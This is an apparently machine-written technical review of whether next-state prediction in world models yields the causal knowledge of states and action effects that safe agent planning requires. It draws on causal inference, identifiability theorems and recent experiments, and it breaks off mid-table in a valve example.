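# Whether next-state prediction gives agents the causal understanding that safe planning needs

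## What next-state prediction is and what safe planning requires of it

Next-state prediction trains an AI model to predict what happens next in an environment, given a record of what has happened so far and an action. The model might predict the next frame from a robot's camera, the next position in a game, or the text a terminal prints after a command. Researchers call a model that can do this a world model. Control engineers have long used such models to steer machines, and reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward) uses them for planning. Agents built on language models, which browse the web, edit code and run commands, have started using them more recently. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys world models for these agents and dates the field's rapid growth from 2025.

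Next-state prediction is appealing partly for safety, since an agent that can foresee the effects of its actions could check a plan before carrying it out and reject it if it ends badly. It is less clear whether training on next states produces that kind of foresight, because the training data reflects the choices of whoever was acting when it was recorded, and a planner needs to know what would happen under choices that nobody made.

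### Agents and the prediction loss

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the standard description of an agent. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$. The agent usually sees only part of that state, the observation $o_t$, and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the agent receives a new observation. The agent's history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_t)$ is everything it has seen and done so far, and its policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. For a coding agent, the state includes every file and running process on the computer, the observation is a few lines of terminal output, and the action is the next command.

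The training data are triples of history, action and next observation, which some behaviour policy produced: human demonstrators, an earlier version of the agent, or a mixture. A model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability to each possible next observation, and training raises the probability of the one that actually followed. Equivalently, it lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)\big].$$

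Some systems predict a compressed representation of the next observation. Others don't take the action as an input, because most video comes without a record of who did what. Their predictions therefore average over what people in the videos tended to do.

A standard rearrangement shows what this loss rewards. The gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_h \sum_a \pi_b(a \mid h)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid h,a)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid h,a)\big),$$

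where $\pi_b(a \mid h)$ is how often the behaviour policy took action $a$ after history $h$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's prediction lies from what followed in the data. Each error counts in proportion to how often someone took the action. A large mistake about an action that occurs once in ten thousand steps barely moves the loss, and a mistake about an action that never occurs does not move it at all.

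Developers can build next-state prediction into an agent in several ways. They can add a prediction loss, called an auxiliary loss, to the reward or imitation loss that trains the same network. They can use predictions in the reward. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a world model predicts the next observation for each of several candidate actions, and an estimate of how promising each predicted observation looks goes into the training signal. Developers can also train the agent on prediction before it learns its tasks, which is one of two uses tried in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026). They can use a separate model in place of the environment, so that a planner can compare the predicted results of several actions and pick one. Or they can have a language model write a line or two, before it acts, on what the next page will show.

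Accuracy matters much more in some of these uses than in others. An auxiliary loss may help just by giving the network better internal features, in which case occasional wrong predictions do little harm. A planner that queries a separate model, however, treats that model's predictions as correct.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

A planner has to predict what would happen if it took one action rather than another. *Do-JEPA* (2026) points out that models are instead trained to predict what happened next in the log. The vocabulary for this difference comes from the theory of causation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed.

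Its basic object is the structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines this model as having four parts: background variables $U$, which depend on factors outside the model; the variables $V$ that the model is about; a function for each variable in $V$, which computes its value from other variables; and a probability distribution over $U$. The model generates a case by drawing values for $U$ from this distribution and using the functions to compute $V$. An intervention, written $do(X=x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. So $P(Y \mid X=x)$ is the distribution of $Y$ among cases in which $X$ happened to equal $x$, while $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$ is the distribution of $Y$ when someone sets $X$ to $x$ from outside.

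Their worked example is a drug for a disease to which one patient in four has a natural resistance. High blood pressure occurs in 95% of resistant patients and in no one else. Physicians give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of those without it. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every non-resistant patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of non-resistant patients survive.

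| | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survival among patients who happened to get this treatment | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Survival if every patient got this treatment | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The drug looks very beneficial in the records, but giving it to everyone is worse than giving it to no one. Resistance keeps patients alive and also affects their blood pressure in a way that leads to their getting the drug. This is an example of confounding, in which a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome, so their association differs from the action's effect.

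Suppose the records list only treatment and outcome. The best possible next-state predictor then learns the top row of the table, and more data will only make its estimates of those numbers more precise. A planner that relies on these predictions treats everyone, and survival falls from 44% under the physicians' usual practice to 25%.

The problem goes away if the records include blood pressure. Everyone with high blood pressure survives on the drug, and fewer than two in a hundred of the others do. Averaging these rates over the whole population gives 0.25, the correct figure. A planner with this model would treat only the patients with high blood pressure, and 47% of all patients would survive, slightly more than under the physicians. Both models learned by prediction, but the first went wrong because the physicians based their choices on blood pressure, which was missing from its input.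 *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule that any information the policy uses and the model lacks acts as a confounder for the model.

An agent that imitates an expert can make the same error. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that when a sequence model that learned from a well-informed expert generates its own actions, it treats them as evidence of what the expert knew. Its remaining predictions then rest on a fact it has in effect made up. The remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, which carry information about their effects but not about their causes.

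In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions about cause into three levels, from lowest to highest: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Association is the top row of the table, and intervention the bottom row. A counterfactual concerns a particular case that has already happened, such as whether the drug would have saved a patient who went untreated and died. In the example, the answer is yes for about 2% of such patients. No experiment could measure that figure directly, because nobody can go back and treat the same patient. A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those at lower levels, but Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the reverse fails for almost every structural causal model.

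An agent that tries actions itself and records everything it based them on is collecting data about interventions. Pearl's 2018 claim that nearly all machine learning sits on the lowest level of his causal hierarchy is therefore too broad for agents. Problems arise when the data come from someone else's choices or the record is incomplete.

Planning ahead needs the middle level. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, show when the top level is needed. In one of their simulated drives, a red car pulls out of a side street. They gave a driving model the earlier footage and a new trajectory, and asked what the camera would have recorded if the vehicle carrying it had accelerated. The red car vanished from the generated video. This would be a serious mistake in an accident investigation, but it isn't one in planning, because nothing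 in the earlier footage revealed that the car was coming.

### When the data leave the answer open

In a hypothetical second hospital, no patients have hidden resistance, physicians treat a random 29% of patients, and the drug itself raises survival from 32% to 74%. Its records of treatment and outcome would have the same statistics as the first hospital's. The right treatment policy differs between the two hospitals, but no method that uses only these records can determine which hospital they came from, however large the model or dataset.

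Identifiability guarantees that this cannot happen. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) call a class of candidate models identifiable if any two that imply the same distribution over the data are the same model. This strict version is usually too demanding. For example, two models of a tabletop might store the red block and the blue block in opposite slots and still agree on every prediction. The useful version therefore allows models to differ in ways specified in advance, such as a relabelling or rotation of internal coordinates, provided the differences do not affect the question at hand.

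Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. One source is a change in how actions are chosen. If the physicians in the first hospital began to prescribe by coin flip, survival among treated patients would drop from 74% to 25%, although the drug would work as before. A planner causes this kind of shift whenever it departs from the behaviour policy. The environment can also change. If the first hospital moved to a town where 60% of patients are resistant, treating everyone would save 60% and treating no one would save 54%, so treating everyone would become the better blanket policy, whereas treating no one was better in the old town. Even a model with the correct bottom row for the old town would then recommend the wrong policy, unless it had also learned how survival depends on resistance and could detect that resistance had become more common.

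### What a safe planner asks of its model

A safe planner needs correct predictions about actions that are rare or absent in the training data, especially harmful ones. Competent operators avoid harmful actions such as deleting a production database, so the data contain few examples of them. The Qwen Team also lists irreversible operations among the cases where real execution is not feasible. *AnyGoal* (2026) explains that when the data contain little variety of action in a given state, a predictor can fit them while ignoring the action. It then predicts what usually happens in that state, whatever action the planner proposes.

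Rezende and colleagues describe a toy example in which the harmful action is rare. An agent can stay home or go into a forest, where it meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly and can hug it or run away. In training, it mostly hugged teddy bears and ran from grizzlies. A model that predicts reward from the sequence of actions, without seeing which bear turned up, therefore predicts a high reward for going to the forest and hugging. A planner that uses this model goes to the forest, even though staying home is the better choice.

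Telling the planner to avoid unfamiliar actions is sensible and reduces the number of questions the model has to get right, but it doesn't address confounding. The drug was a familiar action that physicians gave to 29% of patients. The planner also needs correct answers after the environment changes, and actions that were familiar before the change may not be familiar after it.

A world model can meet both requirements without predicting everything. Here, a model is causally faithful if its predictions match the interventional distribution for the actions and changes that the planner will consider. It can get small details of the scene wrong if no decision depends on them. Even so, five links must hold for a low prediction loss to lead to a safe plan, and each can fail while the others hold.

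- The model has to recover the state of the environment. A model that merges two states fails this test, yet it can still support good plans if the states differ only in ways that no decision depends on.
- It has to recover the effects of actions. A model can represent the current state perfectly and still be wrong about an untried action. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, treat the two as separate problems with separate conditions.
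- What it has learned has to stay true across environments. The average effect of the drug was correct in one town and misleading in the next.
- The predictions have to be useful for planning. They can be accurate and concern things that the plan does not turn on, or add nothing to what the policy already does well. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, note that accuracy at predicting one step ahead is often a poor guide to how well an agent performs. To find out whether the content of predictions matters, *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) compares training on true next observations with training on mismatched ones.
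- The agent has to use the predictions when it chooses. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, analyses systems that learn from demonstrations to predict a future $y$ and then infer the action that goes with it. Averaged over the predicted futures, the probability of each action is $\sum_y p(y \mid h)\,p(a \mid h,y) = p(a \mid h)$, which is what plain imitation would have learned. Such an agent can forecast accurately and still only copy its demonstrator, because at no point does it compare what would follow from one action with what would follow from another.

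## When prediction recovers the true state of the environment

A low prediction loss shows that a model carries enough information about the state to predict what comes next, but not how the model stores that information. We can scramble any accurate model's internal coordinates in a reversible way and have the next layer unscramble them before each prediction. The new model will make identical predictions. This change doesn't affect a planner that uses only predicted images, but it matters a great deal for a planner that searches through the internal coordinates or a monitor that watches one of them for signs of danger.

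### Why observations alone leave the state scrambled

Statisticians call the mathematical version of this problem nonlinear independent component analysis. The environment has hidden variables $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_N)$, such as the position of a cup and the brightness of a lamp. An unknown function $g$ turns them into an observation $x = g(z)$, such as a camera image. A network $f$ maps the observation back to $N$ numbers, so the combined map from hidden variables to learned numbers is $h = f \circ g$. The goal is for each learned number to track one hidden variable. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence alone does not guarantee this, because different sets of independent variables can produce the same observations.

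*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) illustrates the problem with two independent Gaussian variables, which form a round cloud of points. Suppose we rotate each point around the centre by an angle proportional to its distance from the centre, so that (0.5, 0) makes a quarter turn to (0, 0.5) and (1, 0) makes a half turn to (−1, 0). Every point keeps its distance from the centre, so the cloud looks exactly as it did before, and we can't distinguish the new coordinates from the old ones using any statistic of the cloud. But a straight line through the centre has become a spiral, and each new coordinate depends on both old ones.

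In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that the problem is general. For any set of independent hidden variables, there is a second set that produces the same observations, and changing one variable in the first set changes every variable in the second. As the longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), explains, a method that uses only observations cannot determine which set is real, so its answer must be wrong for at least one of them. They also ran many existing methods and, without some labels, could not tell which of the resulting models separated the variables well.

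So something other than the distribution of single observations has to break the tie. Researchers have found several candidates:

- Time dependence can help because physical quantities often change gradually. The spiral does badly by this standard, since a small drift outward swings its coordinates around the centre.
- An auxiliary variable is something else the learner observes, such as the time of day or the room the camera is in, that shifts the distribution of the hidden variables. The true variables stay independent within every room, while scrambled versions generally do not.
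- Sparse mechanisms are common in environments where each variable affects only a few others. Scrambling makes everything depend on everything, so a learner can prefer the description with the fewest dependencies.
- Interventions change one hidden variable's mechanism at a time. In the right coordinates each change shows up in one place, and in scrambled coordinates it shows up in many.

Causal representation learning tries to recover hidden variables that influence one another. It can't assume the variables are independent, so it usually relies on interventions. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) studies a hard version of the problem, in which the learner isn't told which variables the interventions changed and can't assume a particular form for the equations. This work is relevant to agents because their actions are interventions.

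All four are facts about the environment or the data. A low prediction loss is no evidence that any of them holds.

### A guarantee for Gaussian worlds

Klindt and colleagues prove that one kind of predictive training recovers the true state of the environment, and they identify the special conditions the environment must meet. They study LeJEPA, a method that Balestriero and LeCun proposed in 2025. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), so it compares compressed representations, or embeddings, of related observations without reproducing the pixels.

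The proof starts from three assumptions about the world. The hidden variables are independent of one another. Their distribution is the same at every step. And each variable moves by a fixed rule plus random noise that does not depend on its current value. The main theorem adds that the variables are Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that they all drift at the same rate:

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta.$$

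Here $z'$ is the next state, $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and $\rho$, a number between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a variable's present and next values.

LeJEPA trains the network to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|h(z') - h(z)\|^2\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(z) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_N).$$

The first part, the alignment loss, pulls the embeddings of successive observations together. Without the constraint, a network could reduce this loss to zero by giving every observation the same embedding. The constraint prevents this by requiring the embeddings to follow a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. Once the spread is fixed, the loss equals $2N - 2\sum_i \mathbb{E}[h_i(z')h_i(z)]$, so the network can lower it only by finding features whose values persist from one step to the next.

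The proof compares how strongly different features correlate with their own next values. Suppose a single variable $z$ has a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$ with its next value. For the squared feature $z^2 - 1$, the expected next value is $\rho^2 z^2 + (1-\rho^2) - 1 = \rho^2(z^2 - 1)$, so its correlation is only 0.81. A cubic feature has a correlation of 0.729, and in general a feature of degree $d$ has a correlation of $\rho^d$. These features are the Hermite polynomials, which can be combined to form any function of Gaussian variables with finite variance. Components of different degree are uncorrelated across time, so their contributions add. A feature with 80% of its variance in the linear part and 20% in the squared part therefore has a correlation of 0.882, below the 0.9 of the variable itself.

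Any curvature reduces persistence, so the best embedding is the linear map $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. The spiral satisfies the Gaussian constraint perfectly, but its curvature makes it less persistent than the linear map. The result holds for any network flexible enough to reach the optimum. Klindt and colleagues checked the proof by computer, assuming some standard background results. In simulations with up to 2,048 hidden variables, a linear map from the embedding explained more than 99.9% of the variance in the true state.

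LeJEPA's loss is a very simple form of next-state prediction that uses the present embedding as the forecast of the next one and ignores actions. In simulations with eight hidden variables, adding a trained predictor made almost no difference. Recovery was 0.989 without a predictor, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a small neural network. Recovery has not been proven for the neural network, because a flexible predictor could compensate for a bent embedding, as the extra layer did in the scrambled model at the start of this section.

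### What happens outside those worlds

The Gaussian assumption is necessary as well as sufficient for the best embedding to be linear. Training optimizes for the most persistent feature of each variable, and under the three general assumptions that feature either always increases or always decreases with the variable. It is linear only if the slope of $\log p(z)$ is linear in $z$, where $p$ is the variable's density. Then $\log p$ is quadratic, so $p$ must be Gaussian. In non-Gaussian worlds the best embedding is curved, but this is a milder failure than the spiral because the curve still preserves the order of values.

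Differences in speed between variables are a more serious problem. Suppose one variable has $\rho = 0.99$ and another has $\rho = 0.95$. The square of the slow variable has a correlation of about 0.98, which is higher than the fast variable's. A two-dimensional embedding will then store the slow variable and its square, and drop the fast variable. Klindt and colleagues saw this substitution in their simulations, and their analysis implies that, for recovery to work, the fastest variable can be at most about twice as fast as the slowest. A robot's workspace could easily exceed that limit, for example if a hand moves quickly beneath a slowly swinging crane.

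An embedding with too few dimensions also loses variables. When the true state had eight variables and the embedding had fewer dimensions, the embedding kept some directions of the state almost perfectly and lost the rest. Which directions survive is an open question, and arguably the main one for safety, because the loss does not favour variables whose neglect would be harmful.

Real training also stops short of the optimum. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds the best linear solution, and let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the embedding's covariance is from the identity matrix. With $D = \delta / (2\rho(1-\rho))$, the mean squared distance between the embedding and some rotation of the true state is at most

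$$D + (\varepsilon + D)^2.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.018$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, this gives 0.11. With $\rho = 0.99$ and the same $\delta$, it gives about 1.7, which guarantees nothing about a variable whose variance is 1. When successive observations are nearly identical, every feature changes little between them, so the embedding can be badly distorted even when the gap in the loss is small.

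The most informative experiment uses a simulated robot arm with two joints, a shoulder and a wrist. Klindt and colleagues trained the same kind of network on two sets of images of the arm. For the first set, they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process that the theorem assumes, which spreads the poses evenly around the centre. For the second, they took the angles from 10,000 episodes of an agent that had learned to reach targets.

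| Training images | Variance in shoulder angle explained | Variance in wrist angle explained |
|---|---|---|
| Policy data, successive frames | 71% | none |
| Policy data, eight frames apart (best case) | 80% | 78% |

On the evenly spread data, a linear map from the embedding explained 95% of the variance in the two joint angles together. The policy data violated several assumptions because the wrist spent most of its time near two positions, the shoulder sometimes turned more than half a turn from zero, and the two joints moved at different speeds. Even in the best case, a linear map from the joint angles explained only half of the variance in the embedding, so much of the embedding was a distorted version of the state.

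The experiment can't separate these causes. The test poses were also evenly spread in both conditions, so part of the gap may come from poses that the policy rarely visited. Still, a planner has to consider such poses, and most agents learn from data that resemble the second source. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that approximates a random walk, which is easy for a simulated arm but unacceptable for an agent with access to a live database.

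### What a rotation leaves mixed

Even perfect linear recovery leaves an unknown rotation $Q$. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner working in the embedding still finds the same best actions, at the same expected cost, as one working with the true state, provided that rotating the whole state doesn't change the costs. This means that $\ell(Rz, a) = \ell(z, a)$ for every rotation $R$, and likewise for the cost of the final state. Distance to a goal meets this condition if the goal is also an embedding, because rotations preserve distances. The theorem assumes that the effects of actions are known.

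Many safety constraints are not of this kind. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one learned variable mixes the positions of the two objects, a correction meant for the cup can also move the knife. A developer with some labelled knife positions could use linear regression to find the direction in the embedding that tracks the knife's position. Without labels, the developer can't find that direction from the distribution of the embedding, because rotating a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction leaves it unchanged.

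DSReg gets the missing information from each hidden variable's footprint, which is the set of observed quantities that the variable affects. For example, if an object's position affects sensors 1, 2 and 3, and its colour affects sensors 3, 4 and 5, there are six dependencies. Rotating the pair of variables by 45 degrees gives two new variables that each affect all five sensors, which makes ten dependencies. So the rotation with the fewest dependencies separates the variables.

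Zheng and colleagues prove that this works whenever no two variables affect exactly the same parts of the observation and the dependencies do not cancel exactly. The affected parts may overlap, and one may even contain another, as when a lamp affects the whole image and an object affects part of it. Only the order and sign of the variables remain ambiguous. The method freezes a trained embedding and uses linear regression around each of a sample of points to estimate how the observations change with the embedding. It then searches for the rotation that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of these estimates.

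In tests with simulated and rendered scenes, the method separated variables about as well as a rotation fitted using the true labels. It also improved performance on all six tasks in which a module could use only a few variables, including image editing and control. It failed to separate two variables with identical footprints, as the theory predicts, but it did isolate the pair from everything else.

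The footprint condition is strict for raw pixels, because a footprint includes every pixel that a variable affects in any state. If the cup and the knife can each be anywhere on the table, their footprints are the same and the theorem does not apply. The practical method might still separate them, because it uses dependencies around one point at a time, and the two objects cover different pixels at any moment. DSReg also starts from an embedding that is already linear in the true state. On a benchmark of simple shapes, the first stage only partly achieved this, which limited the final result. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

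Another approach builds separate slots for objects into the network. Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, hide some objects' past states during training, so that the model has to infer them from the other objects. On a benchmark of questions about colliding objects, this raised accuracy on counterfactual questions from 48% to 69%. The name could mislead, because *Causal-JEPA* uses "causal" to mean predictive dependencies that stay stable when objects are hidden, and explicitly makes no claim to have identified causes.

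### A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

The theorems above concern the best solution in environments that meet their assumptions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what an ordinary network learns from prediction in a world whose laws are known. They simulated ten million solar systems, wrote the positions of the sun and planets as sequences of tokens, and trained a transformer (the type of network used in language models) to predict the next token. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in position.

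To find out what the model had learned, the researchers tested what it could easily learn next. Someone who understands Newtonian mechanics should need few examples to learn a new task that depends on positions, velocities and masses. So the researchers trained the model further on many small artificial tasks of this kind, and checked whether it gave similar answers for situations with similar states and different answers for situations with different states. It often didn't, and it also did poorly at predicting the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system after training on 1% of the true values.

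A larger version of the force test used an automatic search to find a formula that matched the model's predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's inverse-square law. The same search recovered the correct law every time from a comparison model that had the true state as its input.

Their results on the board game Othello suggest an explanation. Models trained to predict the next move nearly always chose legal moves. But when they had to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the right one. They had merged positions that the training task did little to make them distinguish, though a planner may need to distinguish them. On small new tasks about the board, a transformer trained on Othello gave consistent answers for identical boards no more often than an untrained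 one (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect), and it was worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84).

The force test required information about planets' masses that was barely present in the training data. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so a heavy planet and a light one can follow nearly the same path under very different forces. Acceleration, which does not depend on the planet's mass, would have been a fairer target.

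In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) identified a different problem in how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring positions had nothing in common. Liu and colleagues found that the published model's token representations captured position only roughly, with an $R^2$ of 0.86. They then trained new models on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs to keep errors from building up. In their simulated systems, the force depended only on the planet's position.

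These models predicted well, but what they learned depended on how much of the past they could see:

| Past positions the model can see | Force, linear readout ($R^2$) | Shape of the orbit, linear readout ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Given a long history of positions, the model fitted an ellipse and continued it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. It had to work out the force when it was given only the last two positions, $r_{t-1}$ and $r_t$. The next position after a short interval $\Delta t$ is roughly $2r_t - r_{t-1} + a\,\Delta t^2$, where $a$ is the acceleration produced by the force, so the model could not predict it accurately from two positions without working out that force.

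The models with the longer history also made more accurate predictions, so choosing by prediction error would have favoured the models that represent force less well. This is evidence against the idea that lowering the loss will eventually produce the underlying law. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would cope better with unfamiliar situations. Their remedy also relied on knowing in advance that two positions are enough, and designers of agents rarely know how much history is enough in a messy environment.

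Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to testing a network by training it further, because this changes the network and may destroy the knowledge the test is supposed to detect. They left the networks unchanged and fitted only a linear readout. When the original model predicted well, the readout recovered physical quantities in simulations outside the training range, including the inverse-square pattern of gravity, with correlations above 0.90. Methods that retrained the network could lower the correlation to about 0.05. In their replication of the orbit experiment, retraining made the network discard quantities that change over time, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass.

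Retraining can also lead a tester to overestimate what the network already knew. In a simulated supernova, the original model predicted poorly and the fixed readout found little, but full retraining still gave fairly accurate energy estimates because it taught the network something new.

These results are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues, because the two tests measure different things. A linear readout shows that someone who knows what to look for and has labelled examples can extract the information from the network. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to monitor a known quantity. Vafa and colleagues measured whether the network relies on that information when it learns something new, which matters more for an agent that has to adapt by itself. So far, there is considerably better evidence that prediction leaves usable information about the state inside a network than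 that the network relies on it in later learning.

Even a perfectly recovered state does not determine which law governs it. For example, gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, can explain a planet's circular orbit, but so can a spring-like pull that grows in proportion to the distance. If the two forces are equal at the planet's actual distance, they produce the same orbit forever. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) uses the same kind of ambiguity to show that even an endless recording without noise can fail to identify the law behind it. The two laws would differ if something pushed the planet twice as far out, because gravity would fall to a quarter while the spring-like pull would double. A model that recovered the planet's position and velocity exactly would still have no basis for predicting the effect of that push, because the recording shows only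 the undisturbed orbit.

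## When prediction recovers the effects of actions

A recording of a planet's orbit does not determine what a push would do, because it contains no pushes. Agents' training data, by contrast, contain actions, so a model could in principle learn their effects. Whether it does depends on why the behaviour policy chose each action and how many alternatives it tried.

### Two conditions on the data

Yu gives a short proof that a next-state predictor learns the effects of actions if the data meet certain conditions. Let $Y(a)$ be the next state that would follow if someone set the action to $a$, whatever the behaviour policy would have chosen. The two conditions that matter in practice are:

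- No hidden common cause. Once we know the history $h$, the policy's choice of action carries no further information about $Y(a)$.
- Coverage. After history $h$, the policy takes action $a$ with a probability above zero.

Then

$$P(y \mid h, do(a)) = P(Y(a)=y \mid h) = P(Y(a)=y \mid h, a) = P(y \mid h, a).$$

The first equality is the definition of an intervention. The second holds because, without a hidden common cause, the cases in which the policy chose $a$ are a fair sample of all cases with history $h$. The third holds because the recorded next state in those cases is $Y(a)$. Coverage ensures that such cases exist. Next-state prediction estimates the last expression, so under these conditions an ordinary predictor can learn the effects of actions without any causal inference methods, as Madapathi (2026) also notes in *Outcome-Aware Agents*.

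Both conditions are needed. The two hospitals with identical records showed that a hidden common cause can keep prediction from recovering the effects of actions, even when both actions are taken often. Yu illustrates the need for coverage with a behaviour policy that always takes action 0, which always leads to outcome 0. The data would be the same whether action 1 led to outcome 0 or outcome 1.

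Yu also calculates the regret that this ignorance causes. Suppose the familiar action always gives a reward of 1/2, and an untried action gives either 1 or 0. A learner with only the old data must choose the same way in both cases. If it takes the untried action with probability $p$, it falls short of the best choice by $(1-p)/2$ when the action is good and by $p/2$ when it is bad, so its worst-case regret is at least 1/4. An imitator never takes the untried action, so its regret can reach 1/2. A single trial shows which case holds and removes the regret. But this measure treats a missed benefit and an equal harm as equally bad, and it ignores any harm from the trial itself, so it is a poor guide for an agent whose one trial might delete a database.

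An agent's own logs meet the first condition if they record everything the policy took as input. Logs of human work rarely meet it, because people act on information they never write down, such as what they see, remember or hear from a colleague. Coverage is hard to get from either source, since skilled operators and well-trained agents tend to repeat the same action in a given situation.

A model that doesn't take the action as an input can't learn these effects even from perfect data. Yu proves that its error in predicting the outcomes of particular actions can't fall below the mutual information between action and outcome. If two equally likely actions lead to two different outcomes with certainty, the minimum error is one bit per prediction. The best such model gives each outcome a probability of one half, whichever action the planner is considering.

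A hidden common cause can produce large prediction errors, which can grow as a model predicts further ahead. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) simulated systems in which a hidden factor influenced both the action and a later state. When they intervened on the action, the squared error of a predictor trained on observations rose from 0.043 to 16.3 as the strength of the hidden influence increased from 0 to 1. The error of a model with the true causal structure stayed at 0.040. In further tests, the gap widened from 1.3 to 4.8 as the models predicted further ahead, and it roughly halved when the observed action revealed more about the hidden factor.

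### Learning the state and the effects together

Yu's proof assumes the history is given, but a robot must extract the state from camera images before it can predict. In their paper on controlled world models, Zhang and colleagues ask when one training objective can recover both the state and the effects of actions.

They assume a hidden state $z_t$ that follows a standard Gaussian distribution, an unknown but invertible function $g$ that turns it into an observation, and linear dynamics:

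$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + \xi_t.$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves by itself, $B$ describes how actions change it, and $\xi_t$ is Gaussian noise. State and action are jointly Gaussian under the behaviour policy. An encoder $h$ turns each observation into an embedding, and a predictor $F$ predicts the next embedding from the current one and the action. Training minimises the squared prediction error while keeping the embedding's distribution standard Gaussian, as in LeJEPA.

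Two numbers determine whether their guarantee applies. The representation margin is

$$\gamma_{\text{rep}} = \lambda_{\min}(R) - \lambda_{\max}(R)^2, \qquad R = \mathrm{Cov}(A z_t + B a_t),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue of $R$ is the share of the variance in one direction of the next state that the current state and action predict. Curved features, such as the square of a variable, can reach at most $\lambda_{\max}^2$. With eigenvalues of 0.6 and 0.5, every true direction is therefore more predictable than any curved feature, because 0.5 is greater than 0.36. With 0.6 and 0.3, a curved feature could displace the weaker direction. This is the counterpart, for worlds with actions, of the limit on differences in speed that Klindt and colleagues found.

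The transition margin puts a number on action coverage:

$$\rho_{\text{tr}} = \lambda_{\min}\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(a_t \mid z_t)]\big).$$

It measures how much the action still varies once the state is fixed, in the direction in which it varies least.

If both margins are positive, Zhang and colleagues prove that every model with the lowest possible loss satisfies

$$h(g(z)) = Qz, \qquad F(Qz, a) = Q(Az + Ba)$$

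for some rotation or reflection $Q$. The model recovers the average effect of every action in every state, including actions far from the usual ones. This reach comes from the Gaussian assumption, because Gaussian noise gives every action some chance of occurring and a continuous predictor can't be wrong only in the gaps. The menu of a coding agent is different. No amount of small random variation around "list the files" produces the command that deletes them.

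The setting also excludes hidden common causes, because the observation reveals the whole state and the remaining variation in the action is independent of the noise in the next state. So the theorem addresses coverage but not confounding.

### How a good fit can hide the wrong sign

A one-dimensional example shows what happens when the transition margin is zero. Let $z$ be the pressure in a tank relative to its normal level, and let $a$ be the setting of a valve. The next pressure is $z' = Az + Ba + \text{noise}$. Suppose the operators always set $a = z$. The data then depend only on the sum $A + B$. If that sum is 0.8, the pairs $(0.5, 0.3)$ and $(0.9, -0.1)$ both predict $0.8z$ and fit the data equally well. When the pressure is 1, they give these predictions:

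| Valve setting | Next pressure if $A=0.5$, $B=0.3$ | Next pressure if $A=0.9$, $B=-0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the operators' choice) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

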